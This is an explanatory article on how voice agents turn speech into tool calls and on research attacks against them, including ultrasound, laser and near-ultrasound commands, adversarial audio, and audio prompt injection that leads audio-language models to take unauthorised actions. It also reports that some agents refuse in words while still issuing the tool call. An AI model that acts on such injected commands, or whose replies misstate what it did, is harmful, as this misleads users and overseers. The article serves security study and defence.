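# Voice-controlled AI agents and hidden audio attacks on their speech recognition

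## How a spoken command becomes an action

A voice agent is an AI system that takes spoken input and can act through tools, for example by sending an email or controlling a device. Voice agents include the assistants on phones and smart speakers, and newer systems that handle customer calls. Anyone who can get sound to an agent's microphone, or into a recording that it processes, may be able to give it a false command, which is an instruction that the agent acts on although no authorised user gave it. Researchers have produced false commands with signals that a microphone registers but humans cannot hear (inaudible commands), and with slightly altered recordings that a machine interprets differently from a human listener (adversarial audio). How these attacks work, and where a defence could stop them, depends on the steps between the sound and the action.

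### From microphone to effect

When a user wakes a phone's assistant and says "send Anna the address", the microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, and a converter measures that signal at short, regular intervals. In Apple's account of "Hey Siri", this produces 16,000 numbers per second. Every later step works from these numbers, which carry no label showing whether the sound came from the owner, a visitor or a loudspeaker.

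The next step is detecting the wake word. A small detector on the iPhone runs all the time and divides the audio into frames of about a hundredth of a second. It passes about twenty frames at once to a neural network, which estimates the probability of each of about twenty classes of speech sound. The detector then adds up the evidence for the right sounds in the right order, and if the total exceeds a threshold, a larger network checks the same audio. The phone also compares the voice with samples that the owner recorded during set-up. A later article by Apple describes another check, which uses the whole utterance to judge whether the speaker was addressing the device. Some other agents have no wake word. Developers who stream live audio to a voice model through OpenAI's Realtime interface can let the software detect speech from its volume, and by default the model then responds whenever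 the speech stops.

Speech recognition turns the sound into words. It typically scores several candidate sentences, and "send Anna the address" may score only a little higher than "send Hannah the address". The language model receives the highest-scoring text along with the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, description and required details, such as a recipient and a message. The model has to work out which Anna and which address the user meant. It then produces a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something. Here the call would name the messaging tool, Anna's contact entry and the text of the address.

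The language model does not send the message itself. Another program receives the model's tool call, may check a permission or ask the user to confirm, and passes the message to the messaging service. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, distinguishes selecting a tool from running it, and adds that running it does not prove that the intended change took place. The conversation is also poor evidence of what the agent did. According to *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle phone calls, a transcript can contain "your card is frozen" although the agent called no tool, or a correct refusal that came after the agent had already disclosed the account data.

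Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the moment when a provisional interpretation starts to govern a plan, a stored record or an executable request. A conventional system waits for the speaker to finish and finalises the transcript before obtaining a tool call. The system in *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) starts predictable calls while the user is still talking, which cut the median wait from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. An early weather lookup is harmless because the software can discard the result, but an early message to Anna may already have been sent when the user says "no, wait".

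### Two designs, and what each leaves to inspect

The steps above describe a pipeline, in which speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis are separate components that pass text between them. An audio language model instead takes in sound without first transcribing it. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build one. Some models convert sound into discrete units that the language model processes much like pieces of text, while others feed it continuous numerical features through an adaptor. Both kinds can use tone of voice, background noise or a second speaker, most of which a plain transcript drops.

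Both designs are in current use. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* offers a "chained" pipeline, a single voice model that interprets audio and calls tools, and GPT-Live, a mixed form in which one model listens and speaks while a separate backend reasons and uses the tools. *From Text to Voice* (2026) compared pipelines with single voice models on the same ordinary tool-calling tasks and found modest differences that depended on the model and the task. But according to *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a pipeline was still the only workable choice in March 2026 for a company that wanted to host a real-time, tool-using agent entirely on its own machines.

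The difference is larger for oversight. A pipeline leaves a transcript, which is the exact text the language model acted on. A developer can store it, and a program can check it against a policy before the agent replies. But because the transcript contains only words, if a hidden sound causes the recogniser to output "send Anna the address", the log entry looks the same as one from a genuine request, and only the original audio could show the difference.

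With an audio language model, the transcript is optional. OpenAI's Realtime interface leaves it off by default. When a developer switches it on, a separate model writes it, possibly after the voice model has already responded. OpenAI tells developers to treat the text as "a rough guide" because it can differ from what the voice model understood. In an example from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the transcript read "I had otoo accident", while the voice model had correctly understood "auto accident". That mismatch did no harm, but the same gap could allow a sound to steer the voice model and leave a harmless-looking transcript in the log, because the attacker needs to affect only one of the two models.

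OpenAI suggests asking the voice model itself for a transcript in a second request, which costs three to five times as much as the ordinary transcript if the request covers only the latest turn. This should reduce mismatches, but the new transcript still does not record the model's first interpretation, because the model processes the audio again under different instructions.

In both designs, an investigator can also examine the recording (if someone kept it), the tool call and the state of the service afterwards. The tool call is arguably the easiest to check automatically, because it has a fixed structure and a program can compare the recipient or the amount with a rule, whichever design produced it.

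### Why machines and people hear the same sound differently

Recognising speech means ignoring differences in sound that don't change the words. "Anna" is the same word in a high voice or a low one, across a table or across a room. A neural network also learns to ignore irrelevant differences through training, but it won't necessarily ignore the same ones as a person.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), using two networks that recognise spoken words. For each clip of natural speech, they synthesised a different sound that produced nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of the network, so the network still assigned it to the original word. Twenty listeners then tried to identify the word from 793 possibilities. They did markedly worse when the sounds were matched at a late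 stage of processing, and often could not recognise those sounds at all.

The opposite mismatch can also occur when a change too small for a person to notice makes a network recognize a different word. Feather and colleagues found that the two weaknesses do not reliably occur together, so fixing one does not guarantee fixing the other. They tested research models on a narrow task, and the experiment does not give a failure rate for any product. It does show how a machine can recognize a word in a sound that is meaningless to people. Microphones can add to the mismatch by picking up signals that people cannot hear.

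### Three kinds of failure

A voice agent can send the wrong message for quite different reasons. One is an accidental mishearing, in which the authorised user spoke and the system got the words wrong. Some of these errors matter more than others, and Xu and colleagues note that a mistaken name or number can alter the whole operation. If the system hears "Hannah" instead of "Anna" in a four-word request to send an address, the other three words are right but the address still goes to the wrong person. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) ran two pipelines and GPT-Live through 77 simulated freight negotiations each, and similarly concluded that a pipeline needs safeguards for spoken amounts. An obvious safeguard is to read the name or amount back to the user.

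In the second kind of failure, the system recognizes the words correctly, but they come from a bystander or a television. The agent treats them as an order from its user, though nobody intended any harm. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), which presents a detector for speech addressed to a device, lists television dialogue with a questioning intonation as the most common false trigger. Wang and colleagues stress that perceiving an instruction does not establish who gave it, to whom, or with what authority.

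Audio language models could in principle use the sound of a voice to tell the user from a bystander. Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026) tested this in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* In 400 of their test cases, a user begins the conversation, and then either the same user or a more distant bystander speaks the same command. The correct response to the bystander is silence. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the correct tool for 96% of the user's commands but stayed silent for only 1% of the bystander's. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent for 7%. Kimi-Audio had the highest rate of silence among the six models, at 14%, but chose the correct tool for barely half of the user's commands.

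Additional training raised the figure to 91.3% for one model, which still followed the nearby user's commands, so the skill can be learned. It is less certain how well the skill would transfer to other conditions, because the voices were synthetic and the speaker's voice, the distance and a short pause all changed together. The final test also reused the voices and kinds of script from training, and the bystanders were not trying to imitate anyone.

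A deliberately caused false command differs from both because an attacker chooses the outcome first, then looks for a sound that produces it. That sound may be plain speech from a loudspeaker, an inaudible command or adversarial audio. The attacker does not have to be in the room. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) study audio prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in sound that an agent processes for its user, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a meeting recording that an outsider has altered.

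### Average error and deliberate error

Developers usually report speech recognition quality as a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. They calculate it on ordinary recordings, sometimes with noise. Apple similarly used thousands of hours of podcasts and other audio to estimate how often its wake-word detector fires by mistake, aiming to measure rates as low as one false alarm a week. These are sensible tests of daily use, but an attacker can choose a sound unlike anything in the test recordings and needs only one that works.

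*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) measured the same recognisers on clean speech and under two deliberate attacks. One attack fitted a separate disturbance to each recording, and the other used a single disturbance for many recordings. The table gives some of the English results, with the rise in word error rate in percentage points.

| Model | Error on clean speech | Rise, disturbance fitted to each recording | Rise, one disturbance for many recordings |
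|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 69.1 | 10.9 |
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 88.5 | 2.7 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 31.1 | 16.6 |

The last two models are almost equally accurate on clean speech, yet one attack did nearly three times as much damage to Whisper base as to Wav2Vec, and the other damaged Wav2Vec more. Across all the models, Shah and colleagues found that more accurate recognisers tended to be more robust, but the relationship was much weaker for attacks than for ordinary disturbances. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) showed that OpenAI's Whisper copes well with random noise but has no comparable resistance to adversarial noise. The attacks in the table only garbled the transcript, so the figures do not measure how often an attacker could plant a chosen command.

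Repetition is the other reason why an average misleads. An illustration with invented numbers: suppose that a chosen false command works in 40% of independent attempts. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

This calculation doesn't use the ordinary error rate, so the result is the same whether the recogniser gets one word in ten wrong or one in a thousand. It does assume that each attempt is independent. If the 40% instead means that the sound always works on four devices in ten and never on the rest, repeating it doesn't help the attacker.

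### Reading the results of an attack or a defence

What an attack's result shows depends on the access the attacker had. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's internals, for example from downloading an open model with all its parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only send input, such as audio clips to a commercial service, and observe the output. An attack transfers when it is made for one model and also works on another, so an attacker can develop it with white-box access and then use it on a black-box system. Chen and colleagues prepared recordings on models whose internals they knew, and found that the recordings could make commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take unauthorised actions. They also note that many providers publish their models or close relatives of them, which makes transfer easier than to an unrelated system.

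The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the system did what the attacker intended. Chen and colleagues report averages of 79% to 96% across 13 models, for user requests that were not used to prepare the audio. The rate depends on which step a study counts as success. If 40 of 100 altered recordings produce the intended tool call and the messaging service rejects 15 of those calls, the rate is 40% for tool calls and 25% for messages sent.

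A defence's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. A filter that flags 20 of 1,000 genuine requests has a rate of 2%. In a household that makes 50 requests a day, that filter would wrongly flag an average of one a day, even if nobody attacks.

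## First attacks on voice assistants, 2016 to 2023

### Broadcasts that set off the devices

Some of the earliest false commands were accidental and came from television and radio. In 2014, a Microsoft commercial showed the actor Aaron Paul using voice control on the company's Xbox games console. According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017), the commercial was blamed for turning on consoles across the United States and launching a game. In early 2016, the radio network NPR broadcast a story about Alexa, the assistant on Amazon's Echo smart speaker. NPR's follow-up the next week, *Listen Up* (2016), reported that the story had activated listeners' devices and that one had reset a man's thermostat to 70 degrees Fahrenheit.

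The best-known case happened in San Diego in January 2017. A local station reported that a six-year-old girl in Texas had ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her parents' Echo. A presenter repeated the gist of her order on air, including the wake word, and viewers complained that their own Echos had then tried to order dollhouses. It is unclear how many did. The Register wrote of "plenty of viewers", while *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (Hackett, 2017) cited "a handful" of reports and the presenter's belief that no device had completed a purchase.

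The incident was possible because the Echo accepted its wake word from any voice and Amazon had switched on voice purchasing by default. Amazon responded that owners could turn purchasing off or require a confirmation code, and it offered free returns of physical goods ordered by accident, Gizmodo reported. This limited the financial damage, but the speaker still accepted commands from strangers unless its owner changed the settings.

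Burger King deliberately used the same weakness three months later. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) described an advert in which an actor spoke Google's wake phrase and asked about the Whopper, so that Google Home speakers near the television would answer. Google appears to have stopped its speakers from responding to the advert the same afternoon. This fix dealt with only one advert, and neither Google's nor Amazon's speakers could tell one person's voice from another's at the time.

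Anyone in the room could hear these commands and cancel them. Meanwhile, researchers had started to look for commands that an owner would not understand or would not hear.

### Commands that sound like noise

Speech recognition first reduces audio to a compact set of features and discards the rest, including much that helps people to follow speech. An attacker can try to keep those features and destroy the rest, which leaves a harsh noise that the machine still recognises. *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the idea. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016), by some of the same researchers, tested it under more realistic conditions and against a stronger recogniser.

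The first experiment in "Hidden Voice Commands" (2016) was a black-box attack on Google's speech recognition. The researchers put a loudspeaker about three metres from an iPhone 6 and a Samsung Galaxy S4 in a conference room, and added recorded noise from places such as a classroom and a shopping mall. They also paid people online to transcribe the same commands, then judged whether each transcription had the right meaning. The table compares results for normal and altered versions of the commands.

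| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, altered | Listeners, normal | Listeners, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Switch on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call emergency services | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack clearly succeeded only with the wake phrase. Altering the emergency call made it harder for the phones to recognize and, if anything, easier for people to understand. The researchers had chosen that version because they thought nobody would understand it, but they could not judge this fairly because they already knew the words. Each figure for the phones comes from only 40 trials. The listeners' figures may overstate what a phone's owner would understand, since the listeners could replay the audio and earned a bonus for correct answers.

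A second, white-box experiment used CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser. Carlini and colleagues could calculate which sounds Sphinx would recognise as the words they wanted, without starting from normal speech. They played one such command 100 times from half a metre away in a quiet room, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times. Only one of 377 transcriptions by human listeners had the right meaning. When the researchers placed one of these sounds between two ordinary spoken sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, which suggests that most took it for noise.

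People could not understand the white-box commands, but the researchers had shown them working only on Sphinx, and preparing one command for a particular loudspeaker took 32 hours. The black-box commands worked on ordinary phones, but many people understood them, and the phones stopped recognising speech beyond 3.5 metres.

Both kinds of attack were also loud and strange. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) warned that owners would not know what their phones were sending unless the phone asked for confirmation and they realised in time what was happening. Still, an owner who hears a burst of harsh noise and then sees the phone light up has some reason to look at it. The next step was to make the commands inaudible.

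### Ultrasound that a microphone turns into speech

A microphone produces an electrical signal nearly proportional to the sound that reaches it, but the signal also contains a small part that follows the square of the input. This slight nonlinearity creates new frequencies from those in the sound. If two tones too high for people to hear arrive together, the electrical signal gains a tone at the difference between their frequencies, which can fall within the range of speech.

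A spoken command carried on ultrasound can reappear inside the microphone as something close to the original speech. The device's own filter then removes the ultrasound and keeps the speech. The resulting digital signal resembles an ordinary recording, although a person standing beside the device hears nothing. The recogniser correctly transcribes the words in the signal, so a more accurate recogniser would be no protection.

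In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) used this effect against 16 models of phone, tablet, computer, watch, speaker and car. These ran seven speech recognition systems, including Apple's Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana, Samsung's S Voice and Huawei's HiVoice. The researchers used inaudible commands to start a video call on an iPhone, switch a phone to airplane mode, play music on an Echo and change the navigation in an Audi. They pointed out that a silent outgoing call would let an attacker listen to the room.

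The attack worked on nearly all the devices, but its maximum distance varied greatly between them. The table gives some of these distances, measured in a room with ordinary office noise.

| Device | Assistant | Command recognised from | Wake word recognised from |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
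| Nexus 7 tablet | Google Now | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p laptop | Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | Built-in system | 10 cm | Does not apply |
| iPhone 5s | Siri | 7.5 cm | 10 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | Failed | 2 cm |

The five Apple products in the table all ran Siri, so most of the variation between them must come from their microphones and the circuits behind them. Zhang and colleagues had to adjust the signal for each model, but two iPhones of the same model behaved alike, so an attacker could buy the same model as the target's and practise on it.

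These conditions favoured the attack, because the device's most susceptible microphone faced the loudspeaker directly and, for the distances in the third column, the researchers had already activated the assistant by hand. Noise made the attack less reliable, particularly for longer commands. On an Apple Watch, the command for airplane mode worked every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. The shorter wake phrase still worked 90% of the time with street noise. When the researchers used a smartphone as the transmitter instead of laboratory equipment, the range was 2 cm, or 27 cm with a small amplifier.

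Attackers also had to get past Siri's check of the owner's voice. The researchers trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others, of which 35 passed the check. This is a weak test of how well Siri protected a human owner. A more basic weakness was that Siri checked the voice only for the wake phrase. Once awake, it recognised a command in all 89 voices.

Song and Mittal (2017) separately found the same effect. *POSTER: Inaudible Voice Commands* reported high success rates against an Android phone and an Echo at two to three metres. Others later described the attack as partly audible at the longer distance. Loudspeakers are nonlinear too, which explains both the audible sound and the short range. If an attacker turns up the ultrasound to reach a more distant device, the loudspeaker itself starts to produce an audible version of the command.

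Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, avoided this problem with a system called LipRead. They divided the command among many small loudspeakers so that their combined sound leakage stayed below the threshold of human hearing, while the target microphone received the whole command. They sent 984 commands to an Echo and 200 to phones, with 130 different background noises. The average distance at which half of the wake words succeeded was 24 feet (7.3 metres), and the maximum was 27 feet for Siri and 30 feet for S Voice. Whole commands had a slightly shorter range, because the recogniser had to recognise every word correctly.

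The Siri phone in this experiment was an iPhone 5s, the same model that had responded to its wake word from no more than 10 cm in 2017. The two teams used different software versions and test procedures, but the gap between 10 cm and 8 metres is too large to ignore. The short distances in the earlier table therefore reflect the attackers' equipment as much as the phones. LipRead could also reach into a house through open windows, but it failed when the doors and windows were closed. Roy and colleagues left open whether more power would overcome that, or would make the ultrasound audible in some other way. They also built a detector for these attacks.

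### Laser light and ordinary loudspeakers

The next attack used laser light instead of sound, and it worked through closed windows. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) showed that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as if it were sound. When the researchers pointed a laser at a microphone and varied the beam's brightness in the pattern of a spoken command, the device received the command.

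In the Light Commands attack, researchers aimed a laser at the microphones of devices running Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal to control them. The greatest distance they tested was 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor they could safely use. The beam also worked between two buildings and through closed glass. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, so moving a speaker away from the window would defeat this attack, but would do less against ultrasound from inside the room. Phones and tablets needed considerably more light than smart speakers.

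A third approach required neither special equipment nor a nearby attacker. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, published by Xia, Chen and Xu in 2023, showed that the victim's own loudspeaker could deliver the command. The signal sits at the upper edge of human hearing, where most adults hear very little but ordinary loudspeakers still work. An attacker can put it in an app, a web page or an online video. The microphone's nonlinearity then recovers the command, as in DolphinAttack.

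The researchers tested two forms of the attack on 17 devices. In the first, a device's loudspeaker played the attack to its own microphone, which worked on 10 devices. Assistants mute or turn down the loudspeaker soon after they detect the wake word, so the attacker had less than a second for the command, but several useful commands were short enough. In the second form, one device played the attack to another nearby, and 16 of the 17 were vulnerable. In one demonstration, a web page on a desktop computer caused an Android phone to open a smart lock.

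These numbers mostly describe a phone lying next to a computer, because Xia and colleagues generally placed the two 25 cm apart when they measured how well the attack worked between devices. An attack on Siri would also require a sample of the owner's voice. Some people may hear the signal, since Zhang and colleagues had avoided part of the same frequency range because children can hear it. In its announcement, *Researchers reveal inaudible cyber-attacks on voice assistant devices*, UTSA, where two of the researchers worked, suggested using earphones, which leave too little sound in the room for the microphone to pick up.

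The iPhone 6 Plus was the only device that resisted both forms, and it had also been the most resistant in 2017. Xia and colleagues traced this to a microphone amplifier that boosts sound less, and so stays close to linear at normal volumes. But the same phone was bad at hearing its owner. It could not pick up a softly spoken command from two metres, whereas the iPhone X and XR managed more than five. Manufacturers that used this amplifier design in other phones might therefore make them harder to attack, but at the expense of the sensitivity to quiet speech that customers wanted.

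### Recordings that people and machines transcribe differently

A second line of work attacked the recogniser rather than the microphone, using adversarial audio made from ordinary speech or music. This was new for speech recognition in 2018, although researchers had been altering images in a similar way for several years. Earlier attempts on speech could only replace a phrase with one that sounded similar.

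Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed that restriction. They had white-box access to Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network for speech recognition, so they could calculate how each small change to a recording would affect the transcript. For each of 100 speech recordings, they chose ten wrong transcripts at random. In all 1,000 cases, they found an altered recording that DeepSpeech transcribed exactly as intended.

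The alteration was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which the researchers compared to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The largest change to the waveform was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's highest peak. They acknowledged that loudness is an imperfect measure of what people notice, and invited readers to listen for themselves. The same method made DeepSpeech find sentences in classical music that contained no speech, though the changes had to be about three times as large relative to the music. It could also make the network transcribe nothing while someone was talking.

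Carlini and Wagner gave the altered files directly to DeepSpeech and did not play them through the air. A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone each change a sound a little, and those changes can easily be larger than those made by the attack. Two years earlier, *Hidden Voice Commands* had reported that Sphinx recognised the researchers' files but not recordings of those files played aloud. The researchers solved this only by measuring how the loudspeaker changed the sound and compensating for it. Carlini and Wagner's much subtler changes in 2018 were more fragile. According to *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019), most of their examples stopped working if someone added random noise too faint to hear.

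*CommanderSong* (2018) showed that commands hidden in songs still worked when a loudspeaker played them. The researchers prepared the songs with white-box access to a recogniser. They also spread the songs through YouTube and radio, which greatly increases the number of devices that a single recording could reach, and people have a harmless reason to play a song. Some of the songs also worked on the commercial recogniser of the Chinese company iFLYTEK, whose technology was in widely used apps such as WeChat.

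The trade-off was a more audible change. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* notes that the method added noticeable noise and that its inventors had confirmed it only with music. The need for a song also limits the attack, because an attacker cannot use one in a room that should be quiet.

Later researchers tried to hide the changes better by using a property of human hearing called masking, in which a loud sound makes it hard to hear quieter sounds at similar frequencies, or just before and after it. An attacker can use a mathematical model of hearing to concentrate the changes where the original recording masks them, which allows larger changes without anyone noticing. *Disappeared Command* (2022) explains that fooling a speech recogniser requires a larger change than fooling an image recogniser, so methods borrowed from images often leave something audible. That work also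 assumed white-box access, and aimed for recordings that would still work when played aloud.

### How the sceptical case has held up

By 2018, there was a good case that these attacks threatened few households. An attacker using ultrasound had to be close to the device, and anyone who can get within a metre of a phone may have easier ways to misuse it. A closed window was enough to stop an ultrasound attack from outside the house. Results varied so much between models that success on one was weak evidence of success on another. The adversarial recordings that sounded most natural had not been shown to work on Siri or Alexa, and the assistants could do little that would make an attack worthwhile. Apart from the broadcasts and Burger King's advert, all of the attacks described above were demonstrations by researchers.

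Later work has weakened the objection about distance the most. LipRead extended the range of ultrasound from under two metres to more than seven, lasers reached 110 metres through glass, and NUIT made the attacker's location irrelevant. Each method still has its own physical requirement. Ultrasound needs an unobstructed path through the air, a laser needs a view of the microphone, and NUIT needs the victim to play a particular file close to a vulnerable device. Researchers also disagree about how much further ultrasound could reach. Roy and colleagues blamed their amplifier for the 25-foot limit, while Sugawara and colleagues attributed it to audible leakage, which a stronger amplifier would not fix.

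Differences between devices protected users less than they first seemed to. The iPhone 5s went from one of the hardest targets to an easy one when attackers had better equipment, and near-ultrasound attacks worked against 16 of 17 devices from six manufacturers. An attacker still has to know the device model and prepare for it. This requirement matters for an attack on one household, but much less for an attack through a video with a large audience, because some viewers will own the right device.

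A better objection was that the attacks transferred poorly to commercial systems, but press coverage at the time obscured this. Smith (2018) wrote in the *New York Times* article *Alexa and Siri Can Hear This Hidden Command. You Can't* that an Echo "might hear" a shopping instruction in a piece of music. Gizmodo Australia then reported that Siri or Alexa did respond to such commands, although Carlini and Wagner had tested neither. Carlini had told Smith only that he was confident he could eventually attack any smart device on the market.

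The evidence since then supports him in part. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) succeeded against all 12 models it tested, seven of them proprietary, including speech services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. That result shows that keeping their internals secret did not make commercial systems safe. But its sounds were unintelligible noise, like those of 2016, so it doesn't show whether natural-sounding recordings transfer. CommanderSong's success with iFLYTEK was the first evidence that they can. *Devil's Whisper* (2020) went further and used altered songs against Google Assistant, Google Home, the Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana.

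A speaker that lights up and announces that the door is open gives its owner a chance to react, but this protection depends on the device and on somebody being there. When a device's loudspeaker targeted its own microphone, Xia and colleagues could silence the reply on three iPhones but not on the other seven vulnerable devices. When the attack came from a second device, they could silence it on 15 of the 16. Even an owner who hears the reply may be too late to undo the action.

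In 2016, perhaps the most reasonable objection was that there was little worth stealing. The researchers' own examples were turning on airplane mode, opening unwanted web pages and posting someone's location. Voice purchases were a more obvious target, but Amazon accepted returns and offered a confirmation code. By the time of *Light Commands*, people had connected their assistants to more valuable things. Sugawara and colleagues opened front doors and garage doors, shopped at the owner's expense, and located, unlocked and started cars linked to a Google account.

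The researchers also found that the codes meant to prevent this were often missing or badly implemented, and that an attacker could sometimes keep guessing until one worked. Before publishing in November 2019, they informed Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook, Ford, Tesla, the lock maker August and a major supplier of microphones. A false command could have more serious consequences than three years earlier, mainly because the assistants could do more, and each new connection also made the older attacks more useful.

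## Voice assistants become agents, and what a false command can do

### Assistants that plan, buy and remember

The assistants that Sugawara and colleagues attacked with lasers could open a garage or start a car, but they carried out one short command at a time. Their successors run on large language models, which can break a request into steps, choose among many services and keep information for later. Amazon built Alexa+ on its own Nova models and on Anthropic's models (Amazon, 2026). It can order takeout, reserve a table, book a ride or arrange a home repair, and it became free for Prime members in the United States in February 2026. Alexa+ retains context, so a conversation can continue over several days. A parent can also email it a school schedule, and it adds the dates to the family calendar. Before the general release, Amazon had already connected it to tens of thousands of services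 and devices, and reported that customers were making three times as many purchases.

Google and Apple have also been turning their voice assistants into agents. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini for Home voice assistant gets Gemini 3.1 upgrade* (2026), a spring update let Google's home speakers carry out complex, multi-step requests, such as adding new items and updating existing lists in one sentence. Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 in September. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) describes a reviewer who tried 125 requests with it.

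An attacker can therefore do more with one accepted command. Older assistants needed a command that named the action, such as switching on airplane mode, but newer ones accept a goal and choose the actions themselves, so a false command can set off several tool calls that the attacker never specified. Wang and colleagues note in their October 2026 survey of security risks in audio agents that each completed action changes the context for the next. The harm may come from a series of actions that each look plausible alone. They also cite a finding that text-based agents can refuse a harmful request in words and still produce the tool call. A voice agent's replies may therefore be an unreliable guide to what it does.

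### Where the agents work and whom they obey

Wang and colleagues sort audio agents into four profiles: conversation, personal tasks, device control, and physical or industrial operation. One product can fit several profiles.

Gemini Live, which runs on Google's home speakers for paying subscribers, belongs mainly to the conversation profile. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a user opens a session with a spoken phrase and can then ask follow-up questions or interrupt. An optional setting, Continued Conversation, also keeps the speaker listening for a few seconds after an ordinary answer. While the speaker is listening in either case, an attacker doesn't need the wake phrase.

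Agents for personal tasks are more attractive targets because they can spend money and use personal data. On Android phones, Gemini can operate apps for food, groceries and rides. Google started with a beta version in the United States and Korea, in which a task begins only on the user's command, the app runs in a separate virtual window without access to the rest of the phone, and the user can watch or stop the task. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the user has to complete the final step, such as placing the order.

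Alexa+ combines personal tasks with control of the home. In October 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using the new Alexa, and introduced an Echo Dot speaker that connects directly to lights, locks and thermostats. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon's shopping assistant had more than 400 million users in a year, but people can also use that assistant in Amazon's app and on its website, so the figure doesn't measure how many shop by voice. Smart-home actions are a better indication of spoken use. In Japan, an Amazon manager told reporters that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion of them in a year, or about seven million a day (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026).

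These home assistants take commands from almost anyone who speaks to them. Amazon offers all of Alexa+'s features to the whole household, and Google's assistant is available to everyone in the home once the owner switches to it. Household managers can limit some functions, such as searching the camera history, to people whose voices the system recognises.

Some devices also take their input from conversations between people. In October 2026, Amazon (2026) announced two Bee devices, a wearable and a phone attachment, that turn the owner's conversations into summaries and to-dos. The owner can connect Bee to Alexa+ and Amazon's shop. Like an assistant that summarises meetings, Bee picks up speech from people who have no authority over it, and it has to distinguish their words from the owner's instructions.

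A call-centre voice agent's job is to talk to strangers, so an attacker can speak to it directly, without ultrasound or a laser. Li, Chen and Wei (2026) report in *Aegis* that banks use voice agents to verify callers and answer account questions, and that the logistics company FleetWorks uses them to coordinate dispatch.

There is less evidence on cars, robots and factories, and it comes mostly from prototypes. Wang and colleagues' survey includes an in-car assistant that SoundHound has demonstrated running on a chip in the vehicle, and CarMem, a research system that remembers a driver's preferences between sessions. For robots and industrial machinery, the survey cites only research. An industrial agent may also respond to sounds other than speech. If a model diagnoses a machine from its noise, an attacker could try to imitate the sound of a fault, and neither a wake phrase nor a voice check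 would hinder this.

Wang and colleagues describe one failure that can occur in all of these places. The agent estimates who spoke and whether that person was addressing it, then applies a policy to decide whether to allow the requested operation. Security fails when the agent allows an operation that the policy would have forbidden if the agent had known who was speaking and to whom. A smart speaker that serves the whole household has a permissive policy, so it will obey nearly any voice that seems to address it. A bank's policy is strict, but it helps only if the agent identifies the caller correctly.

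### Tracing a false command to its effect

A visitor could ask a Google speaker what happened in the house today. If the owner has suitable cameras and pays for Google's Advanced plan, the assistant searches the camera history and reads out a summary, which might reveal when the family is usually away. The request should fail if the household manager has restricted the search to recognised voices, but managers can also open it to guests and children. A disclosure can't be undone, but the attacker has to receive the answer. Someone who sends an inaudible command from outside may not hear the reply, and would need a further action, such as a silent phone call, to get the information out.

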